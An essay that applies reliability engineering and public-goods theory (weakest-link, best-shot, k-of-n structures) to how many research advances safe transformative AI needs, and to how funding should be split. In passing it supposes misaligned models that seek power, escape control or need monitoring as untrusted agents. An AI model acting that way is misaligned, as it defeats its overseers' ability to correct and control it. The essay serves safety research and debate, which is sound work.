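# Safe transformative AI when success needs several advances, or one advance that everyone adopts

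## What does it mean for success to need one advance, several, or all of them?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation about as much as farming or the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) gave the term this deliberately broad meaning in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, while setting priorities for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. It includes AI that could do all the work of human scientists, or most of the world's jobs at roughly human cost. It might also include a system with a few superhuman skills and large gaps elsewhere. Some economists now mean something stronger. *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, which opens a volume of papers from a September 2025 conference at Stanford, concerns systems that match or exceed people in virtually every cognitive domain.

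Alignment research tries to give AI systems the behaviour, goals and values that people intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment in similar terms and notes that current work concentrates on behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment, the failure to avoid, as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. It defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Safe transformative AI means, at a minimum, achieving the transformation without loss of control.

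According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), people have often thought of alignment research as a search for a single solution, whereas engineers in safety-critical fields rely on several protections at once. There are many possibilities between one research result being enough and every result having to work, and economics and reliability engineering already have the mathematics to describe them.

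### How separate efforts combine

A public good is one that everybody in a group enjoys, whoever contributed to it. Economists used to assume that individual contributions to such a good add up, but in 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that they can also combine in other ways. A *summation* good depends on the total. When colleagues collect for a leaving present, ten pounds from one person is as good as one pound from each of ten. A *weakest-link* good depends on the smallest contribution, as a convoy's speed depends on its slowest ship. A *best-shot* good depends only on the largest contribution, as when a family is looking for a lost key and only one of them needs to find it.

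Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to the reliability of computer systems and illustrates them with city walls. A city's defence may depend on the total labour put into its wall, the height of the wall's lowest point, or, if the city has several walls, the height of the highest one. Varian adds that many real systems are mixtures. He also shows that if people differ in how burdensome they find the effort, adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less so, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort very burdensome.

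Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave a formula for intermediate cases. It is a weighted sum in which each contribution's weight depends on its rank by size. If every weight is one, the result is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has weight one and the rest have weight zero, the result is the weakest-link rule. The formula also covers cases he was not considering there. Putting all the weight on the largest contribution gives the best-shot rule. Putting it all on the k-th largest gives the in-between case, where success depends on whether the k-th best effort is good enough.

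It is easy to mistake a problem for a weakest-link one. Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link was an island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along a stretch of coast and the whole island floods if the sea gets over the lowest dyke. Brooks objects in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an islander could build a dyke all the way round their own land. This costs more, but it protects them even if a neighbour's dyke is low. So a problem is weakest-link only if a careful party has no affordable way to protect itself from a careless one.

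### Success as a yes/no function

An *advance* is a research result with a particular job, which it either does or does not do. X₁ equals 1 if the first advance arrives and 0 if it does not, and likewise for the others up to Xₙ. The *success structure* is a function φ(X₁, …, Xₙ) that equals 1 for combinations that produce overall success and 0 for the rest. The variables can also represent checks or adoptions. Huseby and Dahl, in *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, call φ the structure function, and for most purposes they require only that repairing a part never makes the system worse.

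Functions of this kind assume that an advance does no net harm, which may not hold in AI. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that better interpretability (the ability to see how a model works inside) might improve oversight but also enable riskier applications. A safety result with that side effect could leave the world worse off, and these functions would then not describe it.

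Engineers draw such functions as block diagrams. Each part is a block, lines join the blocks, and the system works if at least one path from the left edge to the right edge passes only through working blocks.

- In a **series** diagram all the blocks sit one after another on a single line, so one failure cuts the path. The function φ is the minimum of the Xs. This is the weakest-link rule, with k = n.
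- In a **parallel** diagram every block has its own branch from left to right, so one working block is enough. Now φ is the maximum of the Xs, which is the best-shot rule, with k = 1.
- In a **k-of-n** diagram there is a branch for every set of k blocks, with those k blocks in series along it. For 2-of-3 there are three branches: one through blocks 1 and 2, one through 1 and 3, one through 2 and 3.

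The same block appears on more than one branch of the 2-of-3 diagram, so the diagram shows the logic rather than a physical layout. A 3-of-10 structure would need 120 branches. It is often easier to think about failure. A 3-of-10 structure fails only when at least eight of its ten parts do. Huseby and Dahl also prove that series and parallel structures are the outer limits. Except for systems that always work or never do, any structure that meets their condition works whenever all its parts work and fails whenever they all fail.

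### The chance of at least k successes

Suppose n projects each succeed with probability p, independently of one another. The chance that at least k succeed is the binomial sum

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up over i = k, k + 1, …, n.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i projects succeed, and the rest of the term is the probability of any one such pattern. Take ten projects with a 30% chance each:

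| Advances needed (k) | Chance of overall success at p = 0.3 | p that would give even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.93 |

Every row has the same ten projects, of which three succeed on average. Only the success structure differs, and it changes the chance of overall success from near certainty to about one in 170,000. The last column shows how likely each project must be to succeed for the overall chance to be 50%. This is 7% if one advance is enough and 93% if all ten are necessary, which would be hard to achieve in research.

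*Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a worksheet by Adams from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, gives the example of a rescue that needs six out of eight helicopters, each 80% reliable. The probability that at least six work is 0.797. Adams points out that this figure leaves out common causes, such as a sandstorm that could ground several helicopters together.

He also assumes the same p for every project, but research projects rarely have equal chances of success. Unequal chances have no neat formula, but the calculation is still easy. Multiplying together the expressions (1 − pᵢ) + pᵢy, one for each project, gives a polynomial in which the coefficient of yᵏ is the chance of exactly k successes. Three projects with chances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 give 0.315 + 0.485y + 0.185y² + 0.015y³, so the chance of exactly two successes is 0.185 and the chance of at least two is 0.2.

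### Three meanings of "threshold"

People use the word "threshold" for several different things in this area, and it matters which one they mean.

It can mean the *count* k, the number of advances below which success does not come.

It can also mean a *quality bar* for a single advance. Most research results come in degrees, so someone has to decide how good a result must be to count as a success. Raising the bar lowers p, each project's chance of success, and the effect depends heavily on k, the number of successes needed. If a stricter bar cuts p from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of at least one success in ten projects falls from 0.97 to 0.65, and the chance of at least three falls from 0.62 to 0.07.

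It can also mean a *share of adopters*, the fraction of developers who must use a technique before it protects everyone. This is also a k-of-n structure, with developers in place of projects. Suppose each of twenty developers decides independently and is 95% likely to adopt. The probability that enough of them adopt is 0.36 if all twenty are needed, but 0.92 if eighteen are enough.

### Structures inside structures

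A structure is *nested* when its parts have structures of their own. Consider a safety technique that nobody has found yet. Someone has to discover it, someone has to verify that it works before others stake anything on it, and developers have to adopt it. These are *stages*: all of them must succeed, so they sit in series. Within the stages the rules can differ. Discovery may be best-shot, since one find among ten teams is enough, while adoption may be weakest-link. With ten teams, a single verification step and five developers, the structure is

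φ = max(D₁, …, D₁₀) × V × min(A₁, …, A₅).

Suppose each team has a 0.3 chance of finding the technique, verification has a 0.8 chance of succeeding once there is something to verify, and each developer has a 0.9 chance of adopting the technique once it has passed. Discovery then has a probability of 0.97, adoption 0.59, and overall success about 0.46. These numbers are invented, but the structure is plausible. Blomquist and colleagues, who apply Hirshleifer's rules to AI safety, count formal verification methods and robustness techniques as possible best-shot goods, and in the same passage they want assurance that solutions can spread globally. Casper and colleagues argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives for developers to use them.

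The calculation for a nested structure starts with the innermost parts and works outward. Adams describes a spacecraft that needs two of its four gyroscopes, each of which needs one of its two sensors. If each sensor works with probability 0.5255, each gyroscope works with probability 0.775, and at least two of the four work with probability 0.962.

The chance of success also depends on whether solutions from different research agendas can be combined. Suppose three problems all need solving, there is money for two attempts at each, and every attempt has an even chance of working. If two teams each pursue a complete agenda, and one of them must solve all three problems, the chance of success is about 0.23. If the teams' solutions can be combined, the same six attempts give a chance of about 0.42. Huseby and Dahl prove more generally that duplicating each part of a system is never worse than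 duplicating the whole, provided the parts are independent. In research, the solutions from different agendas must also fit together, and often they may not.

### Long shots and broad coverage

A *long shot* is a project with a small chance of a very large result, and deliberately funding such projects is *outlier-seeking* research. Karnofsky calls this approach to grants hits-based giving. It starts from the highest imaginable impact in a field, even if it is unlikely. *Broad coverage* means spreading effort over many problems or approaches to leave few gaps.

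How does the number of advances needed for success change the best split of a research budget between long shots and broad coverage? If one great result is enough, long shots seem better, because those that fail lose only their budgets. Even then, a long shot can have very little to add, because ten independent ordinary projects, each with a 0.3 chance of success, already give a 0.97 chance that at least one succeeds. If every advance is needed, broad coverage seems better, because a brilliant answer to one problem doesn't solve the others. These extremes don't fully show what happens in between. When success needs three advances, for instance, two are worth no more than none, so an added project can be worth more than the one before it.

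## Which of these structures do people think safe AI has?

Few people who write about safe AI state a success structure outright, but most of their plans and warnings imply one. Some expect a single advance to lead to the rest, some rely on layers of protection, and some think a long list of things must all go right. Others think strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, or apply different rules to different parts of the problem. Much of the disagreement comes from how hard each writer thinks alignment is, and some comes only from how they count advances.

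### One advance that brings the rest

In 2023 OpenAI formed a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. It gave itself four years to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use that AI to solve the rest of the problem.

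Leike has since moved to Anthropic, a rival developer, and still thinks this is the right goal. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike argued that people have to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, but don't have to align a superintelligence directly.

This is a best-shot structure, because one such automated researcher would be enough, whoever built it. Strictly speaking, a second block follows in series, because the automated researcher still has to solve the problem. Leike thinks it would, provided people could solve the problem themselves, since it would be as good as they are.

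Leike's main argument is that people can check a human-level automated alignment researcher, because alignment is their own field and they can read and understand what it does. He also points to recent progress in Anthropic's audits, in which an AI agent tries to lure the company's models into bad behaviour and another model judges the transcripts. On this measure, Anthropic's September 2025 model did much better than those from May, and its November model did better still. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, and he concedes that in 2025 his team made little progress on hard tasks with no clear test of success. Alignment research is such a task, though he thinks researchers can measure progress in many parts of it.

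Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, likes the plan but doubts that it removes the need for other advances. He points out in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) that making the automated researcher trustworthy may itself require solving some of the hard problems. There may also be too little time left once it exists, and people who have never worked on those problems won't be able to give it useful feedback. So the single advance may itself have a weakest-link structure. If a trustworthy automated researcher required four solutions, each with an independent 80% chance of being found, the chance of finding all four would be about 41%.

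### Layers of protection

Engineers usually rely on several protections, which is a more general reason to doubt that a single solution would be enough. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 post that tries to estimate how much of the alignment work is done, names cryptography as one of the few fields where a single hard discovery can solve the problem.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares using one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with layering ten that each fail 10% of the time. If any one of the ten is enough, and they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. Techniques with shared weaknesses would fail together much more often.

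In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes stacking defences so that all of them would have to fail before an incident occurred, and considers it likely that no single intervention is "the solution". This is the best-shot rule again, with k = 1, but it applies to protections already in place, whereas Leike's applies to a discovery that nobody has made yet.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published a more detailed plan. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out two lines of defence against misalignment:

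- The first is to train a model that does not pursue the wrong goals. Developers improve their ability to judge its behaviour, use those judgements to train it, and work out which situations the training must cover.
- The second assumes that the first has failed. Developers treat the model as they would an untrustworthy employee, limiting its access and monitoring what it does.

Either line might prevent a disaster alone, so the two sit in parallel. The steps within the first line sit more nearly in series, because good judgements are no use if training ignores them. The plan also covers misuse by people, which needs its own defences, and Shah and colleagues describe technical work as only half the picture, with governance as the other half. A rough translation is

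φ = max(T, S) × M × G,

where T stands for successful training, S for the system-level defences, M for the defences against misuse and G for adequate governance. Suppose T and S each have a 70% chance, M has 90% and G has 60%, all independent. The two lines of defence together reach 91%, but the chance of overall success is only 49%. The redundancy helps with one factor and leaves the others as they were.

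The plan also relies on what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, the assumption that AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps when computing power and research effort increase gradually. Progress may still be fast, as long as developers can test their defences at each level of capability and fix them before the next. If AI went in one step from today's chatbots to doing all economic work, Shah and colleagues would expect a major problem that nobody had foreseen.

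It also matters whether one layer is enough. If at least eight of the ten techniques that each work 90% of the time have to hold, the chance of failure is 7%, compared with 1% for the single technique. OpenAI may not regard its layers as interchangeable. According to *Quotes on OpenAI’s timelines to automated research safety*, OpenAI described five layers in an October 2025 livestream: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and systemic safety. It called value alignment, meaning what the AI fundamentally cares about, the most important long-term question for superintelligence. If the other four layers could not contain a superintelligence with bad values, value alignment would be a block in series with everything else.

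Layers must also work together in one system. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes several current methods, such as training on human ratings and adjusting a model's internal representations, as easy to combine with the usual way of building models. Other methods rely on a different training process or a new architecture, so a developer may have to choose between them.

### Everything has to go right

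Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the problem since 2001, published a list of "lethalities" in mid-2022 that remains the best-known statement of the pessimistic view. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses it as the baseline for measuring later progress. Its central idea is the *first critical try*. He argues that the first time anyone runs a misaligned system capable of killing everybody, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. People can experiment on weaker systems beforehand, but Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only in stronger ones.

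Losing the chance to retry greatly lowers the odds of success in a weakest-link structure. Suppose a project must solve four problems and has an even chance of solving each at any attempt. It succeeds 6% of the time with one attempt at each problem and 88% of the time with five independent attempts at each, because each problem then needs only one successful attempt, as in a best-shot structure.

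Research on safer systems can restore some of those attempts. Hubinger wants to use *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so they can test a technique against a known answer. Developers could then try a training method many times before it has to work. How much this helps depends on how closely dangerous systems resemble the practice ones.

Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, wrote out a list of what has to go right. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people, and Soares put the chance that it brings ruin above 90% within our lifetimes. His list has three headings:

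- The state of the world must allow a good outcome. For instance, a leading organisation must know of a workable strategy and have time to carry it out.
- Researchers must solve the technical problem, which includes noticing every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it.
- The organisation that builds AGI must behave well. It must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and it must not leak the technology.

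These headings cover about fifteen conditions. "Disjunctive" in the title means that any one of many failures would be enough for ruin. Success would therefore require avoiding all of them, so a parallel structure for ruin is a series structure for success, and the weakest-link rule applies.

Soares adds two qualifications. Some conditions can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation. It might also be possible to bypass the whole list, for example by copying human minds into computers before anyone builds AGI. The commenter titotal objected that the list depends on the unstated premise that an early rogue AI would certainly defeat humanity. Without that premise, stopping the AI is another parallel branch. If people had a 30% chance of stopping it, the chance of survival could not fall below 30%, however long the list. Rob Bensinger,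 who edited the post, replied that human reasoning is weak compared with what is possible. He noted that in Go, only a year passed between the first time a machine beat a professional and the last time a professional beat one of the best machines.

### Do these arguments multiply too many steps?

A long list of conditions can make almost anything look unlikely, a complaint Yudkowsky himself had made about a political forecast. The statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall. Yudkowsky (2016), in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, noted that after Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave 74%. The main mistake was to use the same probability for every stage. The probability for the sixth stage should assume that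 Trump has already passed the first five, and a candidate who has done that is obviously strong.

Soares expected people to turn this charge on him. He agrees that his conditions are correlated, mainly because a world generally competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. So the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances, and adding conditions can't lower it below the chance that humanity is much more competent than he believes.

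Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance that the world is competent enough to meet every condition, and that otherwise each condition has an independent 50% chance of being met. Each condition then has a 55% chance overall. Multiplying fifteen of those chances together gives about one in 8,000, but the true chance of success is just over 10%. Soares can still be pessimistic after this correction, but his pessimism then depends on his low opinion of how the world handles such problems rather than on the number of conditions. He cites the American response to COVID as evidence for that opinion. Someone who thought competence more likely would get a much higher chance of success from the same fifteen conditions.

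People also make the opposite errors. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses how people often fail to multiply at all. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all succeeding, and many people would guess higher. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, TFD describes the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy, in which someone lists many routes to a result and slightly overestimates the probability of each. Ten independent routes to disaster at 5% each give a total risk of 40%, but guessing 10% for each raises it to 65%. TFD adds that people rarely do this calculation explicitly, and instead call the case for something disjunctive and leave the overestimate implicit.

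### A sufficient total

Soares had discussed his list with Alex Lintz, who turned the idea into a model with three "pillars": technical alignment research, safety-conscious decisions about deployment, and coordination between the developers who might deploy AGI. Lintz suggests imagining that success takes 100 points in all. The points might come almost evenly from the three pillars, or 90 of them might come from one pillar and five from each of the others. Some minimum is generally necessary everywhere, because even a cheap and easy technical solution does nothing until leading developers adopt it. In symbols,

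φ = 1 if T + D + C ≥ 100 and each of the three is above a small minimum.

This is Hirshleifer's summation rule with a threshold, plus a mild weakest-link condition. It is also closely related to a k-of-n structure. If every advance were worth ten points, success would need ten advances from any of the pillars, as long as they met the minimums. When advances are unequal, a 60-point advance counts as much as six 10-point ones.

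Lintz's example of a large advance is a foolproof way to read an AI's thoughts. It might be worth 60 points for technical alignment and, because everyone could then see whether a system was safe, perhaps another 60 for deployment decisions with little extra effort. That advance alone would exceed the required total, leaving only the minimum for coordination to be met. The model therefore leaves room for a long shot whose benefits spill over into other pillars, even though it seems to favour steady progress on all of them.

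The best argument that contributions to safety add up is that one does seem able to substitute for another. A developer with a safe lead over its rivals can make up for weak techniques by spending longer on them, and hurried managers don't need to do as much if a technique is excellent. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also treats success as depending on total effort. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he thinks political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

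The model's main weakness is that nobody knows what a point is. Lintz suspects it might break down under closer scrutiny, mainly because the pillars are so entangled. The structure also depends heavily on the minimum. With a minimum of five points per pillar it is nearly a sum, and with 33 it is nearly a weakest-link structure, so two people who accept the model can still disagree about much of what follows from it.

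### Different rules for different parts

Blomquist and colleagues avoid choosing one rule for the whole problem. Alongside the breakthroughs that they count as best-shot, they treat basic safety capability and monitoring, wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, as weakest-link. Disease surveillance is similar, because a danger that starts in one place can spread to all. Shared standards for assessing safety depend on aggregate effort, with many parties contributing to a common result. If success needs all of these, the structure is

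φ = max(B₁, …, Bₘ) × [S₁ + … + Sₙ ≥ s] × min(C₁, …, Cₙ).

The Bs are attempts at a breakthrough, the Ss are contributions to standards, and the Cs show whether each country has the basic capacity. The square bracket equals 1 if the contributions reach the threshold s and 0 otherwise.

Classifying the parts is useful in practice because applying the wrong rule wastes effort. International agreements take more effort than necessary to achieve something each firm could do alone, and work with single firms cannot achieve something that requires countries to act together. But Blomquist and colleagues offer their classification as a possibility, without data to support it, and their classification of standards looks doubtful. They worry that developers will move to places with lighter rules. If developers can do that easily, the laxest jurisdiction matters more than the total effort, and standards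 look weakest-link too. The size of the weakest-link part is also uncertain, because it would shrink if one careful developer could protect everyone else.

Some parts may not fit any of these rules. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers several ways things could go wrong and warns that a remedy for one can make another worse. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted parties would help against some risks, but it would also concentrate power. Spreading access widely would make power less concentrated but increase those other risks. Because more control can do harm, a structure function cannot treat it as one of its blocks. It could only include something like "the right amount of control", which is harder to achieve and much harder to recognise.

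### What counts as one advance?

There is no agreed way to count the advances in any of these structures. Soares's list has three items if one counts headings, or about fifteen if one counts conditions. In a weakest-link structure, dividing a list more finely should not change the overall chance of success, because the smaller pieces should have higher chances that multiply to the same total. In practice, people tend to give every piece a similar, moderately high chance, so longer lists tend to produce lower totals.

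| Pieces that must all succeed | Overall chance if each piece gets 90% | Chance each piece needs for an overall 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 60 | 0.002 | 0.99 |

Someone who never gives any single step more than a 90% chance of success will be pessimistic about anything with fifteen steps. The table also treats the pieces as independent, but closely related pieces of one problem seldom are.

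Dividing a problem can also add conditions that success never required. Alignment researchers often divide theirs into *outer alignment*, specifying or supervising what an AI should do, and *inner alignment*, making sure the AI adopts that aim. Alex Turner objects to a common strategy based on this division, which is to write down what people want very precisely, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), he argues that each step contains an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. He says this turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. If he is right, failing to solve either of them would not show that alignment had failed, because another approach might not require solving them.

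Hubinger divides alignment into two problems, outer and inner alignment, and then divides inner alignment into three threats, so the number of problems depends on which level one counts. Early in 2024 he estimated a 5–10% chance that simply scaling up a model's initial training would cause a catastrophic problem, a 10–15% chance that further training would select for a misaligned character, and a 20–25% chance that long tasks in the real world would reward a model for seeking power. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be between 32% and 43%. By late 2025 he had lowered the first estimate to 1–5%, and he considered the last threat the most worrying.

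Hubinger then names nine lines of work, but a list of research agendas is a poor guide to k, the number of necessary advances. One of the nine, *control*, aims to limit the damage a misaligned model can do, and Hubinger describes it as a second layer of defence. Another, automating alignment research, is a way of doing the other eight. Several more, including interpretability and model organisms, support one another.

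In 2026, Leike names only one hard unsolved problem, which is how to align models when people can no longer understand what the models are doing. Hubinger's outer alignment is much the same problem, so the two largely agree about the obstacle, even though Hubinger names nine lines of work.

The standard for success also matters, because a lower one may make some of the advances unnecessary. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith calls this standard hazy. From his early reading, he took it to mean building AI that people would happily trust with almost unlimited power, but he now thinks that is the wrong standard to focus on. His own definition requires, among other things, being able to get a significant portion of the benefits from some superintelligent systems.

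### How the answer depends on difficulty

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in between. P versus NP is the question in computer science of whether problems with easily checked answers are also easy to solve. Success may have a different structure in each region of the scale.

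At the easy end, developers can see problems and train them away. There may be many problems, but repeated attempts bring the chance of solving each one close to 1, so it hardly matters whether the structure is weakest-link. Hubinger thinks developers would probably succeed in that world. He also considers a problem the size of the Apollo programme quite possible, because today's models are simple enough for people to check, so their good behaviour is little evidence about the hard part. Apollo needed a vast number of components to work together, and it succeeded by spending enough to make each one dependable.

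The P versus NP region resembles a best-shot problem. People who place alignment there tend to believe that most present work will not carry over to superintelligence, and that success depends on some abstract advance that few people are looking for. Leike also believes in a crucial advance but thinks it is in sight, so this belief can accompany either optimism or deep pessimism. The pessimists may also think that the advance is only one of many necessary pieces, and that finding it would not be enough.

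*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares person-years of work to estimate where the field falls on this scale. The figures are rough, and most are AI models' estimates. Steam-engine safety took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. AI safety has taken between 3,600 and 27,000 so far. The post's guess is that the work is 10–20% done, and that alignment is harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than Apollo.

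Its breakdown of the steam-engine work is interesting for anyone dividing a research budget. The principle of a safe boiler is simply to keep the pressure below the level that would burst it. Thermodynamics, the new science that explained how steam engines worked, was essential to doing this well and took perhaps 500 to 1,200 person-years. Inspecting individual boilers took 10,000 to 20,000, about two-thirds of the total.

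## How much is one more project worth when several must succeed?

Funders usually decide whether to add one more research project to those already under way. When a single advance is enough, each further project of the same quality is worth less than the one before. But when success needs several advances, the value of a further project can rise for a long time before it falls, so the decision depends heavily on the size of the existing programme.

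### The chance of being pivotal

Suppose n projects are under way, each with an independent chance p of success, and overall success needs k advances. A funder is thinking of adding another project with the same chance. If k or more of the others succeed, the new project changes nothing, because they were enough without it. If fewer than k − 1 of them succeed, it changes nothing either, because the total falls short even with its help. The new project matters only when exactly k − 1 of the others succeed. It is then *pivotal*, meaning that its own success or failure decides the overall outcome. So its value, measured as the increase in the chance of overall success, is

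p × P(exactly k − 1 of the n others succeed) = p × C(n, k − 1) · pᵏ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹.

Suppose nine independent projects are already funded, and each has a 20% chance of success. If one advance is enough, a tenth such project makes a difference only if it succeeds and the other nine all fail. The nine all fail with probability 0.134, so the tenth raises the chance of overall success by 0.2 × 0.134 = 0.027. If three advances are needed, the tenth makes a difference only if it succeeds and exactly two of the nine do. Exactly two succeed with probability 0.302, so the tenth raises the chance of overall success by 0.2 × 0.302 = 0.060, more than twice as much.

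Engineers call the chance that a part is pivotal its *Birnbaum importance*, after Z. W. Birnbaum, who proposed the measure in 1969. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, defines it as the partial derivative of the system's reliability with respect to the part's reliability, which is how fast the system's chance of working rises as that part improves and the others stay the same. For independent parts that either work or fail, this derivative equals the probability that the part is pivotal.

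The measure also shows which existing project most deserves extra help. Consider again three projects with chances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Their chances of being pivotal are:

| Advances needed (k) | Project with chance 0.1 | Project with chance 0.3 | Project with chance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

If one advance is enough, an extra percentage point of success probability does the most good in the strongest project. If all three are necessary, it does the most good in the weakest. Raising that project's chance from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the overall chance from 0.015 to 0.03. If two are necessary (k = 2), an extra point does equal good in the two weaker projects and less in the strongest.

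A project is often most likely to be pivotal when k, the number of advances needed, is in the middle of its range. Suppose there are nine other projects, each with a 50% chance of success. A tenth project has a 1 in 512 chance of being pivotal if one advance is needed, about a 1 in 4 chance if five are needed, and a 1 in 512 chance if all ten are needed.

### Where returns stop rising

Bien (1973), in *Optimum Allocation of Redundancy Among Subsystems Connected in Series*, worked out when returns begin to diminish. He was studying spacecraft for NASA, and a spare part on a spacecraft adds weight as well as reliability. One of his examples is a radiator made of several hundred separate chambers, at least a certain number of which must work to get rid of a power plant's waste heat.

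The condition comes from comparing two neighbouring projects. Divide the value of a project added to n + 1 others by the value of one added to n others. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

(1 − p) × (n + 1) / (n − k + 2).

Returns are diminishing when this ratio is below 1, which rearranges to Bien's condition:

n > (k − 1)/p − 1.

Multiplying through by p gives p(n + 1) > k − 1. The left side is the expected number of successes from n + 1 projects. So each further project is worth more than the last until the programme is large enough to expect about k − 1 successes, one fewer than it needs. With k = 1 the right side is zero, so returns diminish from the start.

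With p = 0.2 and k = 3, the condition is n > 9. The value of an added project rises up to the tenth, the eleventh is worth the same as the tenth, and each later project is worth less than the one before it. The table shows how much each project increases the chance of overall success.

| Project added | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0.128 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 5th | 0.082 | 0.031 | 0.0003 |
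| 10th | 0.027 | 0.060 | 0.013 |
| 15th | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| 21st | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.044 |
| 30th | 0.0003 | 0.008 | 0.029 |

From the eighth project onwards, a project is worth more if success needs three advances (k = 3) than if it needs one (k = 1). The 21st project is worth about twelve times as much. A funder who believed that one advance was enough would have stopped well before then, even though, if success needed five, this is the point where another project would add the most.

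Another way to see why the values rise and fall is to imagine opening the projects' results one at a time. The tenth project's value is the chance that its result is the third success. The third success can't come before the third result, is most likely to come at the tenth or eleventh, and has probably come by the thirtieth.

If each project is less likely to succeed, the curve stretches over more projects. When p is 0.05 instead of 0.2, returns at k = 3 rise until the fortieth project instead of the tenth. The programme's chance of overall success at that point is about the same in both cases, roughly 0.32.

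### What an underfunded programme buys

If each project has a 20% chance of producing an advance, twenty projects have a 79% chance of producing at least three. Five projects have only a 6% chance, so a quarter of the money buys much less than a quarter of the benefit. Three projects have less than a 1% chance. In a best-shot structure, where one advance is enough, five projects would have a 67% chance of success and twenty would have a 99% chance, so the first quarter of the money would buy about two-thirds of the benefit.

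This is a problem for funders who judge each grant by what it would add to those already made. At k = 3, the first two projects add nothing and the third adds 0.008. Such a funder might never start the programme, even if funding twenty projects would be an excellent use of money. One of Bien's methods for choosing spare parts works similarly. It repeatedly adds the part that increases reliability most for its cost, and he derived his condition to establish when such methods were safe to use.

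But a project's value depends on the size of the whole field, not on one funder's share of it. A donor who can afford a single project adds nothing to an empty field but 0.06 to a field where others already support nine. Small donors can therefore do a lot of good in a k-of-n structure if the whole field is large enough. They have more reason than usual to find out what others are funding and whether that funding will last.

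Rising returns also affect the choice between problems. Suppose two separate problems are each worth solving on their own, and each needs three advances from projects that each have a 20% chance of success. A funder can pay for twenty projects. Putting all of them into one problem gives a 0.79 chance of solving it. Putting ten into each gives a 0.32 chance for each, or 0.64 problems solved on average, so concentrating is better. This remains true up to 24 projects. With 25, a split of twelve and thirteen solves 0.94 problems on average, compared with 0.90 if all 25 go into one problem.

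Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser found in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns* (2008) that this pattern is general. They studied activities whose benefits follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. With two identical activities, a small budget should all go to one, and a large enough budget should be split equally. For budgets in between, the exact shape of the curve determines whether the best division passes through a range of unequal shares or jumps straight from funding one activity to an equal split. If it jumps, the favoured activity loses half its money even though the total budget has grown.

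In the example above, the chance of success per project is greatest when a programme has 17 projects. A total budget for fewer than 17 projects should never be split between the two problems. This assumes that solving one problem is valuable even if nobody solves the other. If both solutions are necessary, spending the whole budget on one problem achieves nothing.

### A few large projects or many small ones

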